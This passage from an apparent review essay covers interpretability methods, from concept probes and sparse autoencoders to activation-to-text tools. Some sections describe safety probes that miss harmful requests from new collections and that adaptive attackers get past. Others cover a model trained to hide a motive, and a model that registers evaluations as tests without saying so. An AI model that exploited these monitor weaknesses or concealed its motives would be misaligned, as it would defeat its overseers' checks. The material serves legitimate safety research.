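If a unit's marked places cover 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 3,000, and 400 pixels belong to both, the score is 400 / 3,600 = 0.11. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for a concept if the score exceeded 0.04, and if several concepts passed, they used the one with the highest score. This threshold is so low that, with the same areas, an overlap of 154 pixels would be enough. A unit could therefore count as a lamp detector even if 85% of the places it responded to most strongly were not lamps.

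The method can only give a unit a name from the list or no name. Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a unit will score badly if it matches a concept that people understand but Broden lacks. Such a unit would look uninterpretable. A unit may also get the closest available name, much as Todorov's simulated cells were labeled "direction cells" because that analysis had no label for mixtures. The method labeled one unit a detector for pedestrian crossings, though a person had described it as responding to horizontal lines.

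Bau and colleagues checked the automatic labels by asking people whether each label fitted the image patches that activated its unit most. They used only units that people had already found interpretable. In the last layer tested, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by a person. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Units in early layers mostly respond to colours and textures, and Bau and colleagues thought the automatic labels did poorly there because Broden had few suitable names.

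Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, replaced the fixed list with examples that the user supplies. Their method, called TCAV, also measures whether a concept affects the network's decision. To ask whether stripes matter when a classifier recognises zebras, a user collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures, and trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart. The classifier's weights give a direction, v, that stands for "striped". For each picture of a zebra, the method then calculates

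S = ∇z · v

Here z is the network's score for "zebra", and the gradient ∇z lists how quickly that score rises with each activation. If S is positive, moving the activations slightly in the "striped" direction would increase z. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive, so 80 out of 100 gives 0.8.

Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different random pictures for comparison, typically 500 times, and discard a concept unless its scores differ consistently from 0.5. This test removed a misleading result in which "dotted" seemed important for zebras. But it would not filter out a property that the user's examples share by accident, because that property would be present in every repetition. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" direction, pinstripes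 came first, perhaps because pictures of chief executives tend to show suits and ties.

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV against a known answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them, and varied how often the captions were wrong. They then removed the captions and checked how well each network still recognised cabs, which showed how much it had relied on the picture rather than the caption. The TCAV scores for "picture" and "caption" closely matched these results. People who looked at saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a decision, correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52% of the time.

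This is good evidence that testing for a named concept can work when the researcher has the right candidates. Kim and colleagues knew both candidates in this experiment because they had added the captions themselves. A user who had not thought of captions would have tested only "picture" and learned nothing about the network's use of captions.

### One network, two sets of photographs

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much the probe dataset matters. They took a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene and explained it twice with each method, once using ADE20k, a collection of 19,733 labelled images, and once using 10,103 images from the Pascal collection. Both collections are part of Broden.

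They first applied Network Dissection to 123 units. For 60 of these, the two collections gave very different labels. Some examples, with their scores:

| Unit | Label from Pascal | Label from ADE20k |
|---|---|---|
| 446 | Television (0.086) | Pool table (0.193) |
| 239 | Horse (0.171) | Pool table (0.069) |
| 384 | Bicycle (0.201) | Washer (0.043) |
| 185 | Horse (0.153) | Chair (0.077) |

"Washer" barely passed the threshold of 0.04, so a stricter threshold would remove some, but not all, of these disagreements. Ramaswamy and colleagues also considered whether a unit might detect two things, with each collection revealing one, but they found that a unit's score for the other collection's concept was usually below 0.04.

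Ramaswamy and colleagues then used TCAV to find a direction for each of 32 concepts in both collections. The classifiers separated pictures with and without the concept reasonably well, so either direction would have seemed trustworthy on its own. They compared each pair of directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The average was about 0.08, and for some concepts, such as "bag" and "box", the two directions were almost at right angles.

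Some of this disagreement may be due to chance. A layer with hundreds of units can separate the same pictures in many ways, and even two classifiers trained on different halves of one collection would not agree perfectly. Comparing such halves would show how much of the disagreement comes from the change of collection. But the result is discouraging for someone who wants to know which direction represents "box", whatever the cause.

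Ramaswamy and colleagues also explained the network's decisions as weighted sums of concepts. With ADE20k, the top concepts for a hockey arena were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard". With Pascal, they were "plaything" and "road". Dogs seemed important for recognising cornfields with Pascal but not with ADE20k. The researchers suspected that such differences arise because the collections contain different proportions of things. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images.

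They advised choosing a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, but few datasets have the necessary labels. A longer list of concepts would leave out less but is harder for people to use. In one test, 125 people looked for an explanation's concepts in pictures. They found 72% of the concepts present when the list had 8 concepts and 57% when it had 32.

A listed concept can also fit the pictures even if the network does not use it to classify them. One method explained "bathroom" using the concepts "toilet", "shower", "countertop", "bathtub" and "screen door". Ramaswamy and colleagues found that all five were harder to learn than "bathroom", so it is doubtful that the network first detects these objects and then uses them to classify the room.

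Ramaswamy and colleagues tested each method on only one kind of network, so the figure of 60 out of 123 may not hold elsewhere.

### One unit, several apparent meanings

Replacing the fixed list with free descriptions does not solve the problem. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, a heavily studied language model from 2018. The sentences came from four collections: questions from Quora, two sets of text from Wikipedia, and novels. For any unit in the last layer, they could then read the ten sentences in each collection that activated it most.

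For unit 221, the top Quora sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences began with a date and described a historical event. In the novels, they described people taking out objects, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher with only one of these collections would have had a clear, consistent account of the unit and no reason to doubt it.

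To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had people look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Two people judged each set without knowing whether it contained top sentences or random ones.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both people found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a unit | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

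The top sentences clearly had something in common, but the patterns often changed with the collection. Each unit had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed an explanation based on how BERT arranges sentences. Each sentence's activations can be treated as a point in space, and similar sentences tend to be close together. The ten sentences that most activate a unit lie at one edge of the cloud of points, so they are often close to each other and therefore alike. The same is true of any direction in the space, whatever the network uses it for. The four collections also occupy different regions, so the sentences at the edge are about something different in each collection. Human imagination also contributed, since one person found patterns in just over half of the sets and another found more than one per set.

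The result for random directions is surprising given an earlier one from Network Dissection. When Bau and colleagues replaced a layer's 256 units with random mixtures of them, the number of distinct concepts they could detect fell by 80%. The two studies used very different networks, but they also used different methods. One advantage of choosing concepts in advance is that a fixed list with a threshold can return no match, whereas a person who may propose any pattern will usually find some pattern in ten similar sentences.

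Bolukbasi and colleagues also checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as the activation of a unit in BERT rose. Within a single collection of text, this was true of 23 to 30% of word-unit pairs. It was true in all four collections for only 1.9%, but this is still more than one would expect if the collections were unrelated. Some directions therefore keep a connection with the same words across very different kinds of text, and a researcher needs several collections to find them.

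Later researchers took this advice. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) examined units that help predict a specific next word, using examples from a large mixture of text sources. Each set of top examples came from at least two sources. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a unit responded most strongly in only one kind of text.

### Information a network contains but does not use

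A probe can also mislead even when it identifies a property correctly. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Verb tense might normally help with this task, so they made a version in which every main verb was in the past tense and tense could not help distinguish one answer from another. They then trained probes to read the tense of new sentences from the networks' activations.

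| Network design | Trained on mixed tenses | Trained on past tense only |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4% | 82.2% |
| Recurrent network, average | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Recurrent network, maximum | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Recurrent network, last state | 80.4% | 78.4% |

Guessing would score 50%. The probes did about equally well whether or not tense could help with the networks' task, and the results for singular and plural nouns were similar. Much of the information came from the word vectors, which are lists of numbers representing each word, learned in an earlier training task. When Ravichander and colleagues started with random vectors instead, probe accuracy for tense fell to between 61 and 64%, but it still depended little on whether tense could help with the task.

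Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task to rule out a hidden use for the property. The task was to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random. The c had no connection to the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Networks with fewer units kept less of this useless information, which suggests that a network with spare capacity may simply not discard it.

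These were small networks of older designs. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, asked a related question about BERT by removing information and seeing whether its predictions got worse. They trained a probe for a property and then removed the direction it had found from every list of activations:

h′ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] · w

For example, if h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), which has no component along w for the probe to use. A second probe may still find the property in another direction, so they repeated the procedure until new probes did about as well as always guessing the most common label. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random directions.

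| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
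| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT relied on parts of speech, since removing information about them damaged its performance far more than removing random directions. But removing information about phrase boundaries did no harm, even though probes had predicted them with over 80% accuracy. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the property's importance. They tested only six properties, so they could have missed a correlation, but the phrase-boundary result is enough to show that a successful probe doesn't prove the model uses the information.

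The result for grammatical role is much weaker than it looks. This layer of BERT has 768 dimensions, so removing 738 leaves only 30, and removing dimensions at random did nearly as much damage.

The phrase result in the table comes from a test in which BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy from 57.7% to between 56 and 57%, slightly more than random removal did. BERT may also use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, or in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

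Removal has the same weakness as the probe that guides it. In the sarcasm example, removal would delete the information about exclamation marks, and any change in the network's behaviour would seem to show that the network uses sarcasm. Elazar and colleagues partly checked for this by giving BERT the correct labels after the removal and retraining its final step. Word prediction recovered for most properties, which suggests that the removal had not deleted much else.

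### Tests on more recent language models

The dependence on chosen data persists in much larger language models. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested probes that are supposed to detect harmful requests, using open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained each probe on one collection of harmful requests and one of harmless requests, then tried it on collections it had not seen. These are the results for the largest model of each family, with the more successful of two training collections:

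| Model | New texts from the training collections | New harmless collection | Two new harmful collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27B | 100.0% | 79.2% | 16.5% and 21.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 99.6% | 85.6% | 13.0% and 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 99.6% | 87.6% | 21.0% and 36.2% |

The probes missed most of the harmful requests in the new collections. Averaging the scores for the harmless collection and the first harmful one gives 48 to 54%, about the same as guessing. Larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones in the same family.

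Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by rewriting harmful requests to ask for something harmless while keeping the same sentence structure. The probes classified only 8 to 37% of these as harmless, compared with 83 to 100% when the researchers also changed the phrasing. The probes also wrongly flagged 40 to 80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases, without using a language model, scored above 95% on most of the original collections.

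Wang and colleagues concluded that the probes had learned typical phrasings and trigger words instead of harmfulness. As in the sarcasm example, the harmful and harmless collections differed in style as well as content. The models may still represent harmfulness, and a probe trained on better data might find that representation. Some of the failures may also come from the threshold. If a new collection shifts all the activations in one direction, a probe may classify everything as harmless even if harmful requests still score somewhat higher than harmless ones.

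Researchers who probe for other concepts have reported similar problems:

- **Truth.** *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained probes to tell whether a model's answers were correct on several kinds of question. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and a probe worked on another task only if the two directions were fairly well aligned. "Orthogonal" is a strong word for this, since a similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees.
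- **Language proficiency.** *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) probed Qwen3 models for how well the writer of a text knew the language. The probes worked on familiar collections but lost accuracy on new ones, apparently because they had picked up the language and topic of the texts.

There are exceptions. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) found that probes trained on one kind of grammatical error could often detect others, including errors from different datasets. They were less accurate than probes trained and tested on the same kind of error, by about 7 or 14% on average, depending on where in the sentence the researchers read the activations. So the probes learned something specific to each kind of error, but also something general that wasn't limited to one dataset.

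Researchers have also started to design probe datasets more carefully. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) notes that simple probes for truth often learn a topic such as geography, and combines three kinds of factual statement in equal amounts to prevent this. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) builds datasets that avoid accidentally giving away the label. But one language model wrote all of its examples from a single prompt, and the paper acknowledges that its test scores may therefore be misleading.

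*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) instead trains the probe only on a few directions that distinguish the characters a model can play, such as deceptive ones. These probes transferred better to new datasets than probes trained on the full activations. The paper also points out that a probe may fail on new data even though the model represents the behaviour, so a failed probe is not good evidence that the model lacks a concept.

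### When to look for a named concept

Supervised probes are still useful despite these limits. A company that wants to stop people from using its model for cyber-attacks already knows what it is looking for. A named concept with labelled examples is the right tool for reliably separating dangerous requests from the rest, and the company does not need a full account of what the model represents.

Probes also need little extra computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes detected cyber-attack requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash about as well as a separate language model did, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Errors seemed to fall further when the probe decided the clear cases and passed the rest, about 8% of requests, to a language model. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini.

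The choice of data still matters here, but the developers can test for it. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on harmless requests that resemble attacks as well as on real attacks, which serves the same purpose as adding sincere texts with exclamation marks. They then tested the probes on kinds of input that differed from the training data. Long texts caused particular trouble. Suppose that 20 tokens of an attack each score 5 and every other token scores −1. In a text of 100 tokens, the average is

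(20 × 5 − 80 × 1) / 100 = 0.2

In a text of 10,000 tokens, the average score is −0.99, and the probe misses the attack. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed probes that rely on the highest-scoring tokens or short passages instead of averaging over the whole text. These did better on long inputs, but doing well on all kinds of input also required varied training data. The probes still did little to stop attackers who kept adapting their requests to get past them.

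Doctors grade diabetic eye disease by known signs, so Kim and colleagues used TCAV to test whether a network that grades retinal photographs relied on the same ones. For mild disease, the network gave weight to a type of damage more typical of moderate disease, which was consistent with its known error of often grading mild cases as moderate. The doctor they consulted wanted to tell the network to give that sign less weight, and could say so only because the explanation used concepts doctors already had.

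In these uses, people ask whether a specific property is present or affects a decision. Treating successful probes as an inventory of what the network represents is a mistake. Suppose that a layer has just two units, with activations x and y, and researchers use linear probes to test whether x is positive, whether y is positive, whether x + y is positive, and whether x is greater than y. Linear probes can answer all four questions perfectly, and infinitely many others like them. If each question happened to match a named concept, the researchers could publish a long list of concepts that the layer "represents", although the layer contains only two numbers and the list depends on which questions they thought to ask.

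A list of successful probes also can't show which concepts are missing from it. A monitor for cyber-attacks gives no warning of kinds of misuse that nobody trained it to detect, and Sharkey and colleagues make the same objection to probing in general. This is one reason researchers have turned to methods such as sparse autoencoders, which learn a network's features without labels.

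## Unsupervised feature discovery in artificial networks

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) decomposes a network's activations roughly as matrix factorization decomposed the MIT brain scans. It learns a set of directions whose sums reproduce many recorded activations, and a person or a language model then names each direction.

Researchers turned to SAEs partly because the individual units of a language model don't correspond well to individual concepts. A unit tends to respond to several unrelated things, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position*.

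### Reconstruction and sparsity

An SAE is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns a token's activations, x, into a list of feature strengths, f. The decoder turns f back into an approximation of x:

f = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Each column of W₂ is one learned direction, and f gives the amount of each direction to add. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂, but not the network under study, to reduce

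loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the m features. The number λ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for a shorter description.

Khosla and colleagues summarised thousands of voxels with 20 components, but an SAE usually has more features than the layer has units. Without the sparsity penalty, it could copy its input. The penalty pushes it to represent each token with only a few features. This assumes that a large body of text involves many concepts but any one passage involves only a few.

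The penalty can also lead to the wrong features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Suppose that each of the six has its own direction of length 1, at right angles to the others, and that the activation for a blue square is "blue" plus "square". An SAE with six features can reproduce this activation exactly by setting its "blue" and "square" features to 1, at a penalty of 2λ. An SAE with nine features can have one for every combination. Its "blue square" direction lies halfway between those two directions, so it can reproduce the activation exactly with a strength of √2, at a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the nine combinations, although the network uses six directions.

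### How one feature gets its label

One of the sparse autoencoders that Leask and colleagues trained to study GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, has a feature for Albert Einstein. No one had specified Einstein as a concept to find, but the researchers had made several choices by the time the feature had a name.

The researchers first chose 300 million tokens of web text for the network to read, in passages of at most 128 tokens, and recorded the activations at the eighth layer. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can learn a feature only for something that varies in its training text. In examples listed by Peng and colleagues, an SAE trained on news headlines has features for cats and Hollywood, while one trained on speeches in the US Congress has features for postal reform and for people named Katie or Kathryn.

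Leask and colleagues next chose the size of the dictionary, which is the number of features. They trained SAEs with eight sizes, from 768 to 98,304, and the Einstein feature comes from one with 49,152. They set λ to 0.00008, which left an average of about 42 features active per token. Other designs replace the penalty with a fixed rule. For example, a TopK SAE keeps the k strongest features for each token and sets the rest to zero.

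At this point the feature was only a numbered direction. To label it, Leask and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini passages that activated it to different degrees and asked for an explanation. The choice of passages matters, just as it did for BERT, where the apparent meaning of a unit changed with the collection of sentences.

The label also depends on the available words. A language model can write any phrase, but *Discover-then-Name* (2024) uses CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, to pick a name for each image feature from a large fixed vocabulary. That vocabulary limits the possible names, as Broden's list did.

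Researchers can then test the label. A language model marks which texts in a new set contain the named concept, and the researchers check whether the feature is active in the same texts. This shows how well the label predicts when the feature is active, at least in texts like those tested.

### A plan to end on "rabbit"

The method has found things that nobody had listed in advance. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude Haiku 3.5 continued a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model ended the next line with "rabbit". One feature for words that rhyme with "it" and another for "rabbit" were active as soon as the first line ended. Further experiments, in which Lindsey and colleagues changed the model's activations, confirmed that it had planned the rhyme rather than choosing it near the end of the line. The researchers found the features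 with a variant of an SAE that predicts a later layer's output instead of reconstructing its own input.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, repeated the analysis on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. They used a tool that describes activations in words and can also turn a description back into activations. They took its description of the activations at the end of the first line and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions into activations and took the difference, Δ. Then they added it to the model's own activations, h, at that one position:

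new h = h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the size of the change relative to h. When α was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Still, changing activations from before the second line affected how that line ended, as expected if the model had planned the ending.

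The discovery was that a familiar concept, "rabbit", was active at that moment. A probe for "rabbit" could have found this too, but only if someone had suspected that the model plans its rhymes and had guessed the word. Peng and colleagues use "unknown concept" to mean one that a researcher could not have specified beforehand as the answer to the question.

The same approach works on collections of text. Researchers have used SAEs to find which properties of answers predict people's preferences in chatbot training data. People often preferred toxic answers and often rejected answers that emphasised environmental sustainability. Someone checking the data for known faults might have looked for a preference for toxicity, but probably not for a preference against sustainability.

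### Different dictionaries, different features

If SAEs uncovered the network's own list of features, a larger dictionary should either find the same features or add missing ones. Leask and colleagues tested this by moving features between SAEs of different sizes. They counted a feature as new if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary.

Of the 1,536 features in the larger SAE, 657 (43%) were new by this standard relative to the SAE with 768 features. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE's reconstruction error exceeded the larger one's by 0.48 where this feature was inactive and by 0.77 where it was active, so the smaller SAE was missing information about the phrase. Adding new features to the smaller SAE generally reduced its error, while adding features that resembled its own generally increased it, because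 its reconstruction then included the same information twice.

Small dictionaries are incomplete, while larger ones contain features that can be broken down further. Leask and colleagues showed this by training a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features and used about four of them to describe each direction. It broke the Einstein feature down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words that begin with E. The parts of "Rugby" included sports, Ireland and words that begin with R. To check these breakdowns, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the parts and asked which of five features they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

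The parts also resembled the features of smaller SAEs trained directly on GPT-2, so Einstein is a single feature in one dictionary and a combination of features in another. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is correct and that researchers should pick the size that suits the task.

It is less certain that the Einstein feature is a compound. The meta-SAE has its own sparsity rule and explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Some of the other 45% may be whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Whether GPT-2 treats Einstein as a unit depends on how its later layers use the direction, which this experiment did not test. The evidence also comes from only two language models and does not include the largest SAEs.

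Even SAEs of the same size can learn different features. Hu and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which individual features could differ between independently trained SAEs, but the features occupied reproducible subspaces, meaning the sets of points their directions can reach together. A researcher can therefore have more confidence in a group of features than in any one feature in it.

### Concepts that are not directions

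The sparsity rule also affects which concepts an SAE can separate. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur et al., 2025) shows that each SAE design relies on an assumption about how the network arranges its concepts, and may entirely miss concepts arranged differently.

The standard encoder, with its max(0, …), can pick out a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from everything else. If a network places "cold", "warm" and "hot" at 1, 2 and 3 along a line, each feature is active only on one side of some point on that line. It can therefore pick out "hot", or "warm" and "hot" together, but never "warm" alone.

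A TopK SAE is built on the assumption that concepts differ in angle and all need the same number of dimensions. If k is 3, a concept that needs five directions loses two of them, and a concept that needs only one leaves two slots for irrelevant directions.

Both designs treat a concept as a direction or a sum of directions, but some concepts have a different shape. Leask and colleagues mention a group of GPT-2 features whose reconstructions of the names of the weekdays form a circle. Three directions 120 degrees apart can reproduce every point on a circle, with no more than two active at once. The sparsity penalty is then between λ and 2λ, depending on the day. With seven directions, one for each day, the penalty is always λ, so training will favour seven if the SAE has enough features. A researcher who reads through the features will find "Monday" and "Tuesday" but no feature for the circle,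 which is visible only when someone plots several features together.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts this approach with methods that treat concepts as points. These methods place landmarks along a curve and rebuild each activation from nearby landmarks. They suit a circle better, but they also require the researcher to assume a shape for concepts before seeing any results.

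### What the training text leaves out

The effect of training text is clearest when researchers know what an SAE should find. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 a hidden motive. They trained it on invented documents about a study of reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. According to the study, all reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as liking recipes with chocolate. The researchers then trained Haiku to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why.

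Trenton Bricken and colleagues found that AI agents investigating the model could work out the reason for its behaviour when given an SAE whose training text included the invented documents, but failed with one whose training text did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with an SAE trained only on general text. It had features for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them, and it did not reliably help the agents under any of the conditions tested.

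An auditor who suspects nothing will not know which documents to include. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that if the SAE succeeds only when those documents are included, it may mainly be a way to search them.

SAEs can also find spurious features. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis identified voxels that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. With 8,000 voxels and a one-in-a-thousand threshold, about eight will pass by chance even if none responds to anything.

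Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues cite similar results for SAEs, which can produce plausible features from an untrained network with random weights. Such a network still preserves some of the structure of its input text, so the features may describe the text. Sensible feature labels are therefore weak evidence about what a network has learned.

### Acting on known concepts, discovering unknown ones

If an SAE recovers a network's concepts, its features should be good at detecting them. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) with 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. They trained one classifier on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and another on the features of an SAE for the same model. They also tried the tasks with few examples, with unequal numbers of yes and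 no answers, and with some wrong labels. The SAE classifier did not outperform the activation classifier under any of these conditions.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues got a similar result with 500 concepts. Four simpler methods, including a linear probe and asking a language model, detected the concepts better than an SAE did. Prompting and further training were also better than the SAE at making a model write about a chosen concept.

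Part of the reason is that the features come from the activations, so they can't contain more information about any label ℓ:

I(ℓ; f) ≤ I(ℓ; x)

The SAE also loses some information when its reconstruction is imperfect. It could still have helped by making the remaining information easier to read, but in these tests any such benefit was too small to make up for the loss.

Peng and colleagues argue that these results do not count against SAEs as tools of discovery. In detection and steering, the researcher supplies the concept, but in the study of the couplet the researchers had to find it, which a probe can't do. Peng and colleagues add that a discovery need not rest on the SAE. If a feature suggests that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks, a researcher can label the headlines for surprise directly and count the clicks.

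This is a good defence against false discoveries, including those from random networks, as long as somebody checks the candidates. But checking can't supply missing candidates, such as "make sure", which the SAE with 768 features lacked. An SAE that merges "blue" with "square" may also suggest a narrower hypothesis than the data support.

The audit fits Peng and colleagues' account least well. The agents had to discover a concept that nobody had given them, which is where SAEs should do best, but the SAE trained on general text did not help. The distinction between known and unknown concepts explains why SAEs perform worse than probes, but it does not predict when SAEs will discover a concept. That seems to depend heavily on whether the concept is common enough in the training text.

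Peng and colleagues also cite exceptions from more recent work, in which SAEs did better with known concepts, especially when cost mattered.

### Turning activations into text

An SAE leaves the researcher with thousands of numbered features to interpret. Anthropic wrote in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that such tools "don't speak for themselves". The announcement introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used on the couplet. An NLA has the same overall plan as an SAE, but it uses a written description instead of a list of feature strengths.

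One copy of the language model receives an activation h and writes a description of it, z. A second, shortened copy reads z and tries to reconstruct h. Training rewards both for a small error, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. The descriptions were nonsense at first, so the researchers started by training both copies on summaries of text that Claude Opus 4.5 had written. This gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8.

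An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages written entirely in English. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. In one conversation they did so before the user had mentioned vodka, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training examples, and found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

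They doubt anyone would have thought to ask the right question in advance. Other researchers train models to answer questions about activations, but a question such as "Does the model think the user is Russian?" already names the concept, and the answer may be a guess.

In the audit, agents with an NLA found the hidden motive even without access to the model's training data, which agents with an SAE did not reliably do. The comparison was not quite equal, because the NLA began as a copy of the audited model, which had been trained on the invented documents. An auditor could use the same advantage on a real model. The choice of layer still mattered, since NLAs trained on a later layer produced text about individual habits but never about reward models.

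The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one included a source that the passage did not mention. Statements about general themes were right more often than specific details, as were statements that recurred over several tokens. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only statements about the text, because there is no original to compare with a statement about what the model "believes".

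The researchers approached this problem indirectly by studying whether Opus 4.6 represents its situation as a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions suggested that it did in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten, none of the model's answers stated it. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, this percentage fell or stayed the same in all of them. The descriptions therefore probably track something real, though some of the differences could be noise, and the percentages do not measure how strongly the model represents a test.

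### New priorities in the laboratories

The results on known concepts led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to announce in 2025 that it would give SAEs a lower priority. In December of that year, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and other members wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had made a wider change, from ambitious reverse engineering to solving particular safety problems directly, and would measure its progress by experiment. In a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that one influence was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested.

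Anthropic's team followed a year later. Its long-term aim had been to break networks down into interpretable components and explain how they work together, but on 3 December Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was proving tractable. Such tools were also needed more, because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so people learn less by reading what it writes. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these translations, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

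These decisions are about what is useful soon, and they don't show that a full decomposition is impossible. Some researchers have become more optimistic about one. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its early evidence and that a network's own units are legible without an SAE. Almost none of the units in the last layer of a well-known older image model were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after later changes to the design of such networks, with the same size and training data. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that most units in language models can also be described briefly and that the descriptions predict when the units fire.

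If they are right, researchers can stop choosing a dictionary size and a sparsity rule, but they would still have to choose which texts to run through the network. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, raises this point. Removing the weakest 92% of unit activations increased one model's error by only 2.9%, which suggests that few units matter at any moment. But one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in unexpected situations, and an average over ordinary text is weak evidence about those.

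### Features without a name

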